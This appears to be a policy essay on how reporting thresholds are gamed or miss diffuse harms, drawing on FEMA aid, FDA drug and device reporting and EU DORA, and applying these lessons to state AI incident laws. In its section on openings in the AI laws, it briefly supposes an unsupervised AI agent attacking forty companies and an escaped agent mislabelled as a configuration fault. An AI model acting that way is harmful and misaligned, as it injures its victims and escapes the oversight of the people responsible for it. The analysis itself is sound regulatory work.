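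The most careful evidence suggests that FEMA's own damage assessments favoured counties that supported the president. *Bureaucracy and Political Bias* (Farkas and Kim, 2025) compared the counties that FEMA listed as needing aid after 133 flood disasters with a model of river flow, which officials could not influence. After an average flood, a county was 4 percentage points less likely to be listed if its support for the president was one standard deviation lower. The gap disappeared in the worst floods, and it was much smaller where a career civil servant oversaw the assessment instead of a political appointee. The study covers only disasters that the president later declared, so it can't detect bias in the refusals. But it suggests that politics matters most in moderate floods, where officials have room for judgement.

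The wide gap in approval rates between Democratic-led and Republican-led states in President Trump's second term may have a similar explanation. E&E News' *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding* reports that in his first term he approved 93% of requests from Democratic-led states and 89% from Republican-led ones. The indicator worked the same way in both terms, so it can't explain the change. A White House spokesperson denied any politicisation, and raw approval rates don't adjust for how bad each disaster was.

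### Splitting and relabelling

Splitting one event into several helps avoid a legal duty only where a threshold adds victims or costs together. Drug companies have no reason to do it, because one patient is enough to require a report, and governors have reason to combine storms to reach a threshold. Financial firms do have a reason to split incidents, because they must report a technology failure only if it reaches a certain size. EU rules therefore require them to combine incidents that share a root cause, as Gomez and colleagues note. This shows that regulators foresaw the problem, but not how often firms had split incidents.

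There is much better evidence of relabelling. People who report a medical device problem to the FDA classify it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The FDA requires the death category whenever the device might have contributed to a patient's death or the cause of death is unknown. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) used software that reads the text of each report to check whether reporters had followed this rule. About 17% of the events in which the patient died were in another category, according to a summary of the paper on AHRQ PSNet, a government patient-safety site.

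The study counts labels, so it can't establish motives. Some reporters may not have known the rule, and others may have thought the device was irrelevant. But the errors affected the category that regulators would probably read first.

### Disputing the cause and delaying the date

A company can usually dispute the cause of an event without lying, because the cause is often uncertain. That uncertainty also makes the tactic hard to measure. The FDA's rule for medical devices removes most of the opportunity by requiring companies to report a death even when the cause is unknown. In drug trials, the sponsor decides whether the drug caused the event, and the FDA knowingly accepted the risk of bias.

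Researchers can measure delay because reports are dated. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) describes a study by Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic of 1.6 million reports that drug companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and mid-2014. All of them concerned serious and unexpected events, which companies must report within 15 days. According to the Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, 160,383 reports (9.9%) were late, and 40,464 of those involved a death. Companies reported 88.3% of deaths on time, compared with 90.7% of other events, so a report was about a quarter more likely to be late if the patient had died.

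The researchers suggested an innocent reason, that companies may take longer to verify a death. The rules don't allow extra time for this, but it could explain a delay of a week or two. It is a poor explanation for reports that took over 90 days, which made up more than 5% of death reports and about 4% of other reports. The true delays may be longer than recorded, because companies supply the date they first heard of an event. FDA warning letters have accused manufacturers of fudging that date and of downgrading serious events so that the deadline would not apply.

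A newer study of medical devices found more late reports. Manufacturers have 30 days to report, and BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That total seems to include reports with no usable date. According to MedTech Dive, 71% of about 4.4 million reports were on time, 13.6% were late, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 reports were therefore demonstrably late. Another 680,000 or so can't be classified, and a missing or invalid date can hide a late report. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the deadline is probably reasonable.

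### Separating manipulation from error

None of these studies of drugs and devices proves that a particular company cheated. The strongest proof comes from criminal cases. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly because they had failed to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. The same article describes a manufacturer's 1993 report of fibrosis in mice given gadodiamide, a contrast agent for medical scans. Attorneys did not discover that report until 2010.

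A company can also withhold data about a product that later looks safer than it did at first. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges that included withholding safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. Andrews notes that the FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted the special restrictions three years later, after concluding that it did not raise the risk of heart problems. A reporting duty has to apply before anyone knows whether the product is harmful.

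Statistical evidence can come close to proving that a threshold is being gamed when the cut-off is sharp and many people face it. China's government gave each province "death ceilings" for several kinds of fatal accident, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category. Fisman told the American Economic Association in an interview that provincial leaders made sure to get 1,300 deaths but not 1,301.

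The econlife blog post *a safety incentive that creates unintended consequences*, about research on Chinese safety targets, reports that a suspiciously high number of victims died on the eighth day after an accident. Officials counted a death as accidental only if it occurred within seven days. Some of the improvement in safety may still have been real, and the researchers describe the break at the ceiling only as suggestive of manipulation.

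### How to detect bunching below a cut-off

Fisman and Wang's evidence is an example of bunching, in which too many cases fall just on the convenient side of a threshold. Suppose a regulator requires firms to log the cost of every outage and to send a full report on any that cost $1 million or more. Small outages are slightly more common than large ones, so the number of outages should fall gradually as cost rises.

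| Logged cost | Outages expected | Outages logged |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 to $900,000 | 56 | 56 |
| $900,000 to $1 million | 52 | 70 |
| $1 million to $1.1 million | 48 | 30 |
| $1.1 million to $1.2 million | 44 | 44 |

The regulator gets the expected figures for the two middle bands by drawing a straight line between the outer ones. On that basis, 52 of the 100 outages in the middle bands should be below $1 million, but firms logged 70. If firms had recorded costs honestly, a split at least this lopsided would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times. The best guess is that they moved about 18 outages below $1 million. Justin McCrary published the usual formal version of this test in 2008, and Fisman and Wang cite it.

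With a tenth as many outages, the same proportions would put seven below the line and three above. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the regulator would learn almost nothing.

The test has other limits. Firms that hurry to end an outage before it costs $1 million would produce the same pattern by doing what the regulator wants. People also like round numbers, which can create a pile-up near a round cut-off. And the test finds only events whose reported severity somebody changed slightly. A death filed as a malfunction does not appear just below a threshold, so finding it requires reading the file, as the software in the device study did.

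Gaming is also harder to detect under a reporting law because the regulator usually receives only the cases above the threshold. California's emergency office could look for a shortage of incidents with 51 to 55 casualties, but it has no list of those with 46 to 50 to compare them with. Even with such a list, it would need a large number of AI disasters to detect a pattern.

### Openings in the AI laws

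There is no public evidence so far that an AI company has used any of these methods to avoid reporting an incident, but the definitions leave room for most of them.

California counts casualties and losses from a "single incident". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times might not qualify. Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, attacks forty companies in a month and does $30 million of damage to each. The total of $1.2 billion crosses the $1 billion threshold if the attacks count as one incident, but each attack reaches only 3% of it if they are counted separately. The developer's security team might routinely open a separate file for each attack, so the incident could be split without its lawyers doing anything.

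The statute also gives no method for valuing damage. An assessor who counts only destroyed equipment might arrive at $700 million, while one who also counts lost data might arrive at $1.1 billion. The European Commission's draft test compares the cost of damage with the purchase price, so an assessor could similarly choose between repair quotes.

A model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. If a criminal used a frontier model together with ordinary hacking tools, the developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model. Nobody can rerun the attack that way to check, so an honest developer and an evasive one might make the same argument.

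The deception category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the company decides what its evaluations are for. A developer could describe a large, permanent testing programme as designed to elicit deception, among other things, and then treat anything that happens inside it as exempt. A written statement of purpose, dated before each test, would make this harder. The Labor Code's definitions, as Public.Law reproduces them, don't explain "loss of control", so a company might log an escaped agent as a configuration fault.

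A company can also stretch California's deadline by arguing over when it "discovered" an incident. Illinois's reasonable-belief test is harder to exploit this way, because an investigator can check emails and alerts to see when the company had the facts. Under either law, though, a company can keep the deadline from starting by not reviewing its logs.

### Defences and their costs

The obvious answer to splitting is to group related events. Gomez and colleagues' criteria combine incidents that share a technical, capability-related or contextual root cause within a set period, which would catch the forty attacks. But companies must then record small incidents and investigate their causes before they know whether a duty exists. The rule also needs limits, because thousands of unrelated failures may involve the same popular model, so the model itself is not a useful root cause for grouping them.

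Outside verification makes it harder to manipulate an estimate, but the verifier must be independent as well as have access. FEMA staff check damage alongside state officials, and the assessments still showed signs of early stopping and political bias. Farkas and Kim's river model was a better check because it used data that neither side controlled. For an AI incident, insurers' claims or a victim's own records might provide a similar check. Verification takes time, so it suits follow-up reports better than first reports.

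Auditors can look for relabelling among the cases that a company decided not to report. Suppose a company has 1,000 such files and an auditor reads 50 at random. If 5% of the files are wrongly classified, the auditor has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are, the chance falls to about 40%. Random audits are therefore much better at discouraging habitual misclassification than at catching a single misclassified incident, which may be the one that matters. Auditors would also see sensitive security information. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but it does not expressly require this kind.

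Employees may know about a single incident that the company has buried. According to LawAI, SB 53 protects any employee from retaliation for telling the authorities that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. This helps, but it depends on the same definition of a critical safety incident that the company may be gaming. If the company's lawyers can plausibly argue that an event fell below the threshold, the employee has to judge whether a court would find it reasonable to believe otherwise.

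Under California's AI law, only "covered employees", whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, have protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks "covered employees" could include anyone with security duties or only part of a safety team. A danger to 49 people would apparently not count, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also does not expressly protect someone who goes to the public, even in an emergency. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

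The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for a large developer, though an employee can also sue for damages. Wider protection could lead more people to disclose trade secrets or raise alarms about incidents they only partly understood. LawAI points out that a company can reduce mistaken alarms by telling staff when it has filed a report.

Penalties work only if they are large relative to what a company gains by staying quiet. Suppose a report would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, and the state has a one-in-four chance of discovering an unreported incident. If the fine were the only consequence of discovery, it would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting the cheaper choice on average. California's maximum is $1 million. Discovery would also bring bad publicity and lawsuits, which add to the deterrent. But the drug rules suggest that companies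 may miss even a clear deadline if no one enforces it. Rita Redberg, then chief editor of the journal that published the study of late drug reports, said that the FDA had taken no disciplinary action against companies that missed the deadline.

Heavy penalties for failing to report encourage companies to report everything, which is how the FDA came to receive so many uninformative reports from cancer trials. They also give a company that finds an old incident a reason to keep it hidden, since reporting it late would mean admitting a violation.

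Protecting companies that come forward reduces this second problem. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle. An AI law could waive only the penalty for a late or mistaken report and leave the company liable for the harm itself. Even this would let some companies delay deliberately and then come forward when discovery looked likely. A legislature could limit the waiver to companies that report before the state or a journalist asks, but applying that limit would require establishing who knew what and when.

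## Harms that are spread thin or build up slowly

A threshold can also miss a large harm even when everyone reports honestly, because some harms never take the form of an incident. Suppose an AI billing agent overcharges 50 million customers by $4 each. The total is $200 million, but few customers will notice and fewer will complain.

A product could also make a common harm slightly more common. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 48,183 suicides in 2021 and 49,476 in 2022. If chatbots raised the number by 1%, about 490 more people would die in a year, nearly ten times the casualty threshold in the state AI laws. But that rise would be less than half the ordinary change between those two years, and nobody could identify the extra deaths among the 49,000.

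These two kinds of harm need different remedies. According to Gomez and colleagues, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image alone might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. A rule that adds up recurring incidents can deal with this, because every image is a visible harm with a known source. That rule doesn't help with the suicides, because there is no list of deaths caused by chatbots to add up.

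### Heart attacks that looked ordinary

Drug regulators encountered the second kind of harm with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 until it withdrew the drug in September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, many of them for arthritis. It raised the risk of heart attack, and many of its users were already at risk because of their age.

In the comparison groups of the rofecoxib trials, about 1.45 people in every 1,000 had a heart attack each year, according to *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors. At that rate, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would expect one heart attack among them about every 14 years, or about every seven years if the drug doubled the risk. No doctor could detect that difference from experience. A single heart attack in a 70-year-old is not good reason to suspect a drug, though a single case of liver failure can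 be.

Hardly anyone reported heart attacks as suspected reactions to rofecoxib. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of suspected drug reactions from more than 100 countries. The first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected drug came in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. The statistical score that analysts use to flag possible drug reactions crossed its usual threshold in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

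Then the reports poured in. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 of them, and 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues blame publicity and wonder whether lawyers encouraged some of the reports. (French reports did better. They already showed a disproportionate number of clot-related reactions to rofecoxib by the end of 2001.)

### What trials and health records showed

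The key evidence came from comparing groups of patients. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, describes the main trials.

| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Events on rofecoxib | Events on the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (2000) | 8,076 | Naproxen, an older painkiller | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| ADVANTAGE (2003) | 5,557 | Naproxen | 0.4% | 0.3% |
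| APPROVe (2004) | 2,600 | Placebo | 3.5% | 1.9% |

The events are heart attacks and strokes, plus deaths in the first two trials. ADVANTAGE was inconclusive, but VIGOR found a clear gap between rofecoxib and naproxen, and the FDA had its results in June 2000. Because VIGOR had no untreated group, the gap could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Many people preferred the second explanation, and the label did not warn of the risk until April 2002. APPROVe removed the ambiguity by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo, which could not have prevented heart attacks.

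*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), a large study of patient records, also undermined the naproxen theory by finding that naproxen gave no protection. It followed patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, who had taken painkillers of this family, 8,143 of whom had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The odds of either were 59% higher for people on rofecoxib than for people on celecoxib, its main rival, and more than three times as high at large doses.

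The same study estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is more than 1,700 times the 50-casualty threshold in the state AI laws, but almost none of those cases would have looked like an incident to the doctor treating it.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, mention a much larger potential total of 1.3 million extra events worldwide, which comes from multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. It is very probably too high, because APPROVe's patients took the drug for longer than most people take a painkiller. In the paper's British data, about half of the current users in the comparison group had taken rofecoxib continuously for three months or less, and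 the researchers found no clear extra risk over so short a period.

Health records might have revealed the danger sooner. Patadia and colleagues looked at records covering 30 million people in four European countries and found that, by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were about 4.5 times as frequent among people taking rofecoxib as among people not taking it. That was four years before the VigiBase alarm, but the method did not correct for other differences between the two groups, and collecting the records might have taken up to a year.

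Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records of people who had had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, and compared each person's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. Because each person is compared with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as sex or genes, don't bias the comparison. This method would have given a warning two years after the drug's launch, a year earlier than a more conventional comparison with other patients.

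The faster method has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. When sales are growing, people are more likely to be taking the drug now than a year ago, whether or not they have had a heart attack, so the drug looks more dangerous than it is. Sales were growing in those two years. But a Danish study they cite, which used a method designed to correct for such trends, found that the earliest warning would have come at a year and a half, so the signal was probably real.

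Hospital totals might have raised a question too, but I would not lean on them.

 

*The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of two Boston hospitals, linked an 18.5% rise in hospital stays for heart attacks to the years when both rofecoxib and celecoxib were on sale. The excess vanished within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. The timing is striking, but the drugs probably don't explain the whole rise. Even if they doubled the risk, nearly one in five of the people liable to heart attacks would have had to be taking them.

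All of these studies were also done after researchers knew which drug and which illness to look at, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had to watch thousands of combinations and sort out the false alarms.

### Comparing rates in a trial

Under American clinical trial rules, such events are detected through aggregate analysis, which compares their rates in treated patients and a control group. The control group can be part of the same trial or come from past data (eCFR).

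In APPROVe, which had about 1,300 patients in each group, about 46 people on the drug (3.5%) had a heart attack or stroke, compared with about 25 on placebo (1.9%). No single case would justify a report, but chance alone would produce a gap of 21 cases or more in only a little more than one in a hundred trials.

The regulation does not specify how large the difference must be or how often a sponsor must check, but it sets the same 15-day deadline that applies to a single suspicious case. It also covers findings from studies of patient records and pooled analyses of several trials, whoever conducted them.

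Many trials hide which patients are taking the drug and which are taking the placebo, and nobody can compare the two groups without knowing that. One way around this is to watch the event rate for both groups combined. If the sponsor expected 1.9% of all 2,600 patients to have an event, or about 49 patients, then 71 events would be a reason for a small separate team to look at who was taking the drug. The combined rate is less sensitive than a comparison between the groups, because the placebo group dilutes any effect of the drug.

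FDA first issued draft guidance mainly about aggregate analysis in 2015 and published the final version in 2025. According to the Federal Register notice of the final version, the last round of changes included revising the recommended approaches to reduce the need to reveal who is taking the drug.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Once a drug is on sale there is no control group, and the regulator may have nothing but a pile of reports. It can still ask whether one kind of event takes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The proportional reporting ratio measures this:

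ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the event) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a database holds these reports.

| | Reports of heart attack | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Heart attacks make up 5% of the new drug's reports (20 ÷ 400) and 1% of the others' (500 ÷ 50,000), so the ratio is 5. If the new drug had the same share as the others, it would have about four heart attack reports instead of 20.

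*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common set of cut-offs: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. The example has a chi-square of about 58, so it passes easily.

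The result justifies reading the 20 reports and very little else, because the ratio is calculated only from reports, not from the number of people who took the drug. If 1,600 more patients reported stomach pain, heart attacks would make up 20 of the new drug's 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would fall to 1. If a newspaper story instead prompted 300 more reports of old heart attacks, the ratio would jump to about 46. The risk of heart attack would be unchanged in both cases. Something similar happened with rofecoxib, whose score in VigiBase (a more cautious measure related to this ratio) rose from about 3 when the drug was withdrawn to more than 48 in 2008.

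Cutroneo and colleagues stress that these measures can't estimate a risk or establish a cause, and they criticize the growing number of published studies that use them for both. They consider the method most useful for rare reactions whose usual cause is a drug. Heart attacks are a poor fit because the method depends on people suspecting the drug and reporting it, and almost nobody did so for four years.

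### Heat waves

Disaster aid also misses some harms that are spread thin. California had a record heat wave from 31 August to 9 September 2022, and the state's health department later estimated that 395 more people had died than usual. Roughly 800 people die in California on an ordinary day, so deaths rose by about 5%.

Heat kills people but does little damage to roads or public buildings. Suppose the state and its towns spent $8 million on cooling centres, ambulances and overtime, or 20 cents per resident. That is about a tenth of FEMA's current indicator of $2.01. They would have had to spend about $200,000 per death to reach the indicator through these costs alone.

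Governor Newsom asked for a major disaster declaration, and FEMA refused, saying that it assesses discrete events, not seasonal or general atmospheric conditions. AI incident law has almost the same difficulty with slow harm. FEMA has also maintained that the Stafford Act does not rule out aid for heat if an event exceeds what a state can handle. But no president had declared a major disaster for heat by June 2024, when a coalition of environmental, health and labour groups petitioned FEMA to recognise extreme heat and wildfire smoke as major disasters.

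The automatic triggers proposed by the FEMA Review Council could in principle use temperature instead of property damage. They would still have to account for local climate, because a temperature that is dangerous in Seattle can be normal in Phoenix.

### Chatbots and mental health

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. A separate 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Gomez and colleagues attach the lower figure to all of these conditions together, which understates the total.)

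OpenAI's figures are alarming. They show that people in despair talk to ChatGPT, but not whether the conversations make them safer, make them worse or change nothing. Any product with 800 million users will have a great many users in despair. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the previous year, though this yearly share isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one.

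Newer figures have the same limitation. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which looked for "disempowerment potential", roughly a chatbot's potential to distort what users believe, value or do. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can add this figure to OpenAI's or compare the two, because the companies measured different things.

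AI companies can sometimes get better evidence by comparing groups of users. A company that gives a new model to some users before others temporarily has something close to the two groups of a trial. Suppose a million people use each version, and 1,500 users of the old model show signs of suicidal planning, compared with 1,650 users of the new one. That is a 10% rise, which no single conversation could reveal, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The company would still have to check that the new model wasn't just prompting more people to reveal thoughts they already had.

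Gomez and colleagues call harms like these "standing conditions" because they have no beginning, end or single event to isolate. A duty to report incidents would therefore either never stop or never start, depending on whether a standing condition counts as an incident. They propose adopting the approach of banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report any spike, sustained rise or breach of a limit.

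This proposal is a sensible way to detect a change, but it would miss a product that was harmful from the start. In the European health records, for example, the relative risk for rofecoxib was highest in 2000, at 4.8, and then fell to about 2. A regulator who took the first year as the baseline would have seen a steady improvement. A tolerance has to be based on a comparison outside the product, such as people who don't use it, and nobody has yet agreed what that comparison would be for chatbots.

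### California's companion-chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Courts could read the definition to include or exclude a general assistant like ChatGPT.

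An operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

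None of these duties depends on a death or a minimum number of victims. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.

Yearly referral counts are a weak form of aggregate reporting. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 referrals in one year and 20,000 in the next. Its users may have become more distressed, its user base may have doubled, or its software may have become better at detecting distress. The law doesn't require the operator to report how many users it has, so the office couldn't calculate a rate of referrals per user. An operator that rarely notices distress would also report few referrals, which could look reassuring.

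### Discrimination across many decisions

Some discrimination also shows up only across many applicants, which makes the fundamental-rights part of the EU's definition hard to apply. For example, a hiring tool might pass 30% of male applicants and 22% of equally qualified female applicants.

If a hiring tool passes 30% of men and 22% of women, an employer with 50 applicants of each sex would pass 15 men and 11 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. An employer with 1,000 of each would pass 300 men and 220 women, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 times. The tool is equally unfair in both cases, but only the larger employer, or the tool's maker, would have enough data to prove it.

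New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare, every year, how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and to publish the results. The law doesn't set a gap at which a tool fails or require an urgent report when the audit finds a large one, so any pressure it creates comes from publicity and from other laws against discrimination.

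### Whether these harms belong in incident law

Incident law could reasonably leave these harms out. An incident report needs an event and a date, and slow harm has neither. Periodic reports and research suit it better. Rofecoxib seems to support this, since trials and health records revealed the drug's danger while individual reports added mostly noise. Faster reporting would not have helped much either, because the FDA had the VIGOR trial's results more than four years before the withdrawal but lacked agreement on what they meant.

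I think this is right about individual cases

 but wrong about findings. A slow harm has no date, but the discovery of one does, and the American trial rule relies on this when it gives a sponsor 15 days to report a difference in rates. Periodic reports can be very late. If a companion chatbot began to drive more users into crisis in January 2026, the first report that might hint at it is due in July 2027, eighteen months later.

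Leaving the matter to research also assumes that researchers have the data. The Kaiser study was possible because one organisation held both the prescriptions and the diagnoses. No comparable record links what people say to a chatbot with what happens to them afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies themselves may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects.

A company can avoid a duty to report findings by never doing the analysis. Drug sponsors have less room to do this, because a trial exists to compare two groups and they have to count outcomes such as heart attacks anyway. An AI company that tests a new model on half its users may measure only how long they stay. A duty to report would therefore need to come with a duty to look for harm, which is a much heavier demand than anything in the state laws' definition of an incident.

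Without either duty, California, New York and Illinois would not require the company in the earlier example to tell anyone that it had found a 10% rise in signs of suicidal planning. The EU probably wouldn't either, unless the company could connect the rise with a particular person's death or serious harm.

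## Choices in drafting a reporting threshold

The state laws require reports almost exclusively for harm that has already happened. Their drafters could have set a lower threshold, and a rough calculation shows why that is worth considering.

### When a report is worth its cost

Suppose a report costs $50,000, counting the time of the company's staff and lawyers and of the officials who read it. Suppose also that the incident might be the start of a disaster, and that a report would then avoid $500 million of the loss on average. Reporting is worthwhile when:

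probability of disaster × avoidable loss > cost of a report

If a report costs $50,000 and would prevent a $500 million loss, it breaks even when the probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If a developer thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, a report saves $500,000 on average, ten times its cost. At 1 in 100,000 it saves $5,000, so reporting isn't worth the cost to the developer.

An early report is mostly wasted if it goes to an office that can't act on it, because only avoidable losses count toward the report's value. If a report lets somebody prevent a $10 billion disaster one time in twenty, the avoidable loss is $500 million. If the office receiving the report could prevent the disaster only one time in a thousand, the avoidable loss falls to $10 million and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 200.

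The same formula applies to stronger measures. The costs in this table are invented, apart from keeping the $50,000 report.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| One-page notice | $5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Report | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Independent investigation | $2 million | 1 in 250 |
| Taking the model offline for a while | $50 million | 1 in 10 |

A government therefore needs far better evidence to take a model offline than to ask for a report about it. Taking the model offline would probably prevent more of the loss, which narrows the gap. But even if a report prevented only a hundredth as much, its break-even probability would still be 100 times lower.

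Under the catastrophe category in the state laws, a report is due only after a disaster has happened. By then the harm is certain, but much of the loss can no longer be avoided, so the report can help mainly with future disasters.

A legislature can't simply write the model's break-even figure into a statute, because nobody can tell a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-50,000 one on the day after an incident. Instead, the statute has to name kinds of event that are probably above that figure.

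The model also leaves out the limits of human attention. If every report were exactly at the break-even point, 9,999 out of 10,000 would concern incidents that were never going to become disasters. At ten hours each, those reports would keep more than fifty officials busy for a year. The formula includes the cost of their time, but not the risk that a tired reviewer skims the one report that matters, as doctors may skim uninformative reports from cancer trials.

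The formula also omits the value of what officials can learn from an incident that would never have become a disaster, and this omission has the opposite effect.

Finally, the company bears much of the cost of reporting while strangers get most of the benefit. Suppose a developer expects to lose $10 million of business if it reports. Even if it cared about other people's losses as much as its own, it would wait until the chance of disaster was about 1 in 50. Some of that lost business isn't a loss to society, since customers may move to a safer competitor. This is a good argument for making reports mandatory and for keeping them confidential, so that the company loses less by reporting.

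### A number or a list of outcomes

A numerical threshold such as 50 casualties means fewer reports, but a company has to count victims and estimate the cost of damage before it knows whether it must report.

A threshold based on a list of outcomes, like the one in drug safety, doesn't require counting, but some outcomes are hard to recognise. Gomez and colleagues say that applying the EU's clause on fundamental rights would require someone to identify every relevant legal duty, decide what breaches each one, and work out which signs of a breach a developer could find in its own data.

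Either form favours harm that people already know how to measure, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria do too. They suggest scoring an incident as more severe when the victims are vulnerable. For example, a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to somebody who already has psychosis. This is possible in principle, since developers do estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness. But it would be hard to write into a statute, because a company could dispute the severity of almost any case by disputing what it knew about the user.

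### DORA, a middle way from finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, uses several modest numbers together. Since January 2025 it has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to report major technology incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". An incident must affect critical services and normally meet at least two of six criteria:

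- it affects more than 10% of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them, or a large enough share of transactions or trading partners;
- it lasts more than 24 hours, or takes a critical service down for more than two hours;
- it affects two or more member states;
- it costs the firm more than €100,000;
- it causes significant losses of data;
- it damages the firm's reputation, for which press coverage is enough.

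Requiring two criteria excludes many trivial cases. A three-hour outage that affects 500 clients of a large bank meets the test for downtime but would not be major unless it met another test. Malicious access to systems that support critical functions is an exception. The European Commission treats it as major even when nobody yet knows what the intruders did, because the consequences may appear later. Theft of model weights is similar, but the state AI laws treat it in the opposite way.

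DORA also specifies how to add up costs. A firm counts stolen funds, overtime, compensation to customers, lost revenue and legal advice, and it may not subtract money it later recovers. It leaves out routine maintenance, insurance premiums and improvements made after the incident. California's law has no comparable rule for deciding whether damage exceeds $1 billion.

A firm must combine incidents that happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause, and must check for them every month. Suppose a faulty update locks 40,000 of a large bank's clients out of their accounts in March, another 35,000 in May and another 50,000 in July, for three hours each time. Suppose also that each outage meets only the downtime test. Together they affect 125,000 clients, which meets the client test as well, so the bank must report a major incident. The smallest firms are exempt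 from this rule, presumably because monthly checks would be a heavy burden for them.

The firm sends a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit prevents a slow classification from delaying the notice indefinitely. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

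In the first year, firms reported 3,383 major incidents, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). That is an average of 0.18 per firm, or one every five or six years. The count excludes the approximately 15% of notified incidents for which no final report had arrived by early February 2026. Two thirds of the incidents caused minor or no disruption to clients and transactions.

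The supervisors take this as a sign that firms contained their problems quickly. It could equally mean that the threshold catches many unimportant incidents. Both are probably true to some extent, and some minor reports are acceptable in a system meant to stop trouble from spreading between banks.

Even with numerical criteria, the European Supervisory Authorities found that reporting practices differed between countries and sectors. One firm applied the criteria in its own way for a long period and inflated the total for its whole sector. Many small banks also share the same suppliers, so a single failure could produce dozens of duplicate reports, though the rules allow a supplier to file one report for all the affected firms under certain conditions.

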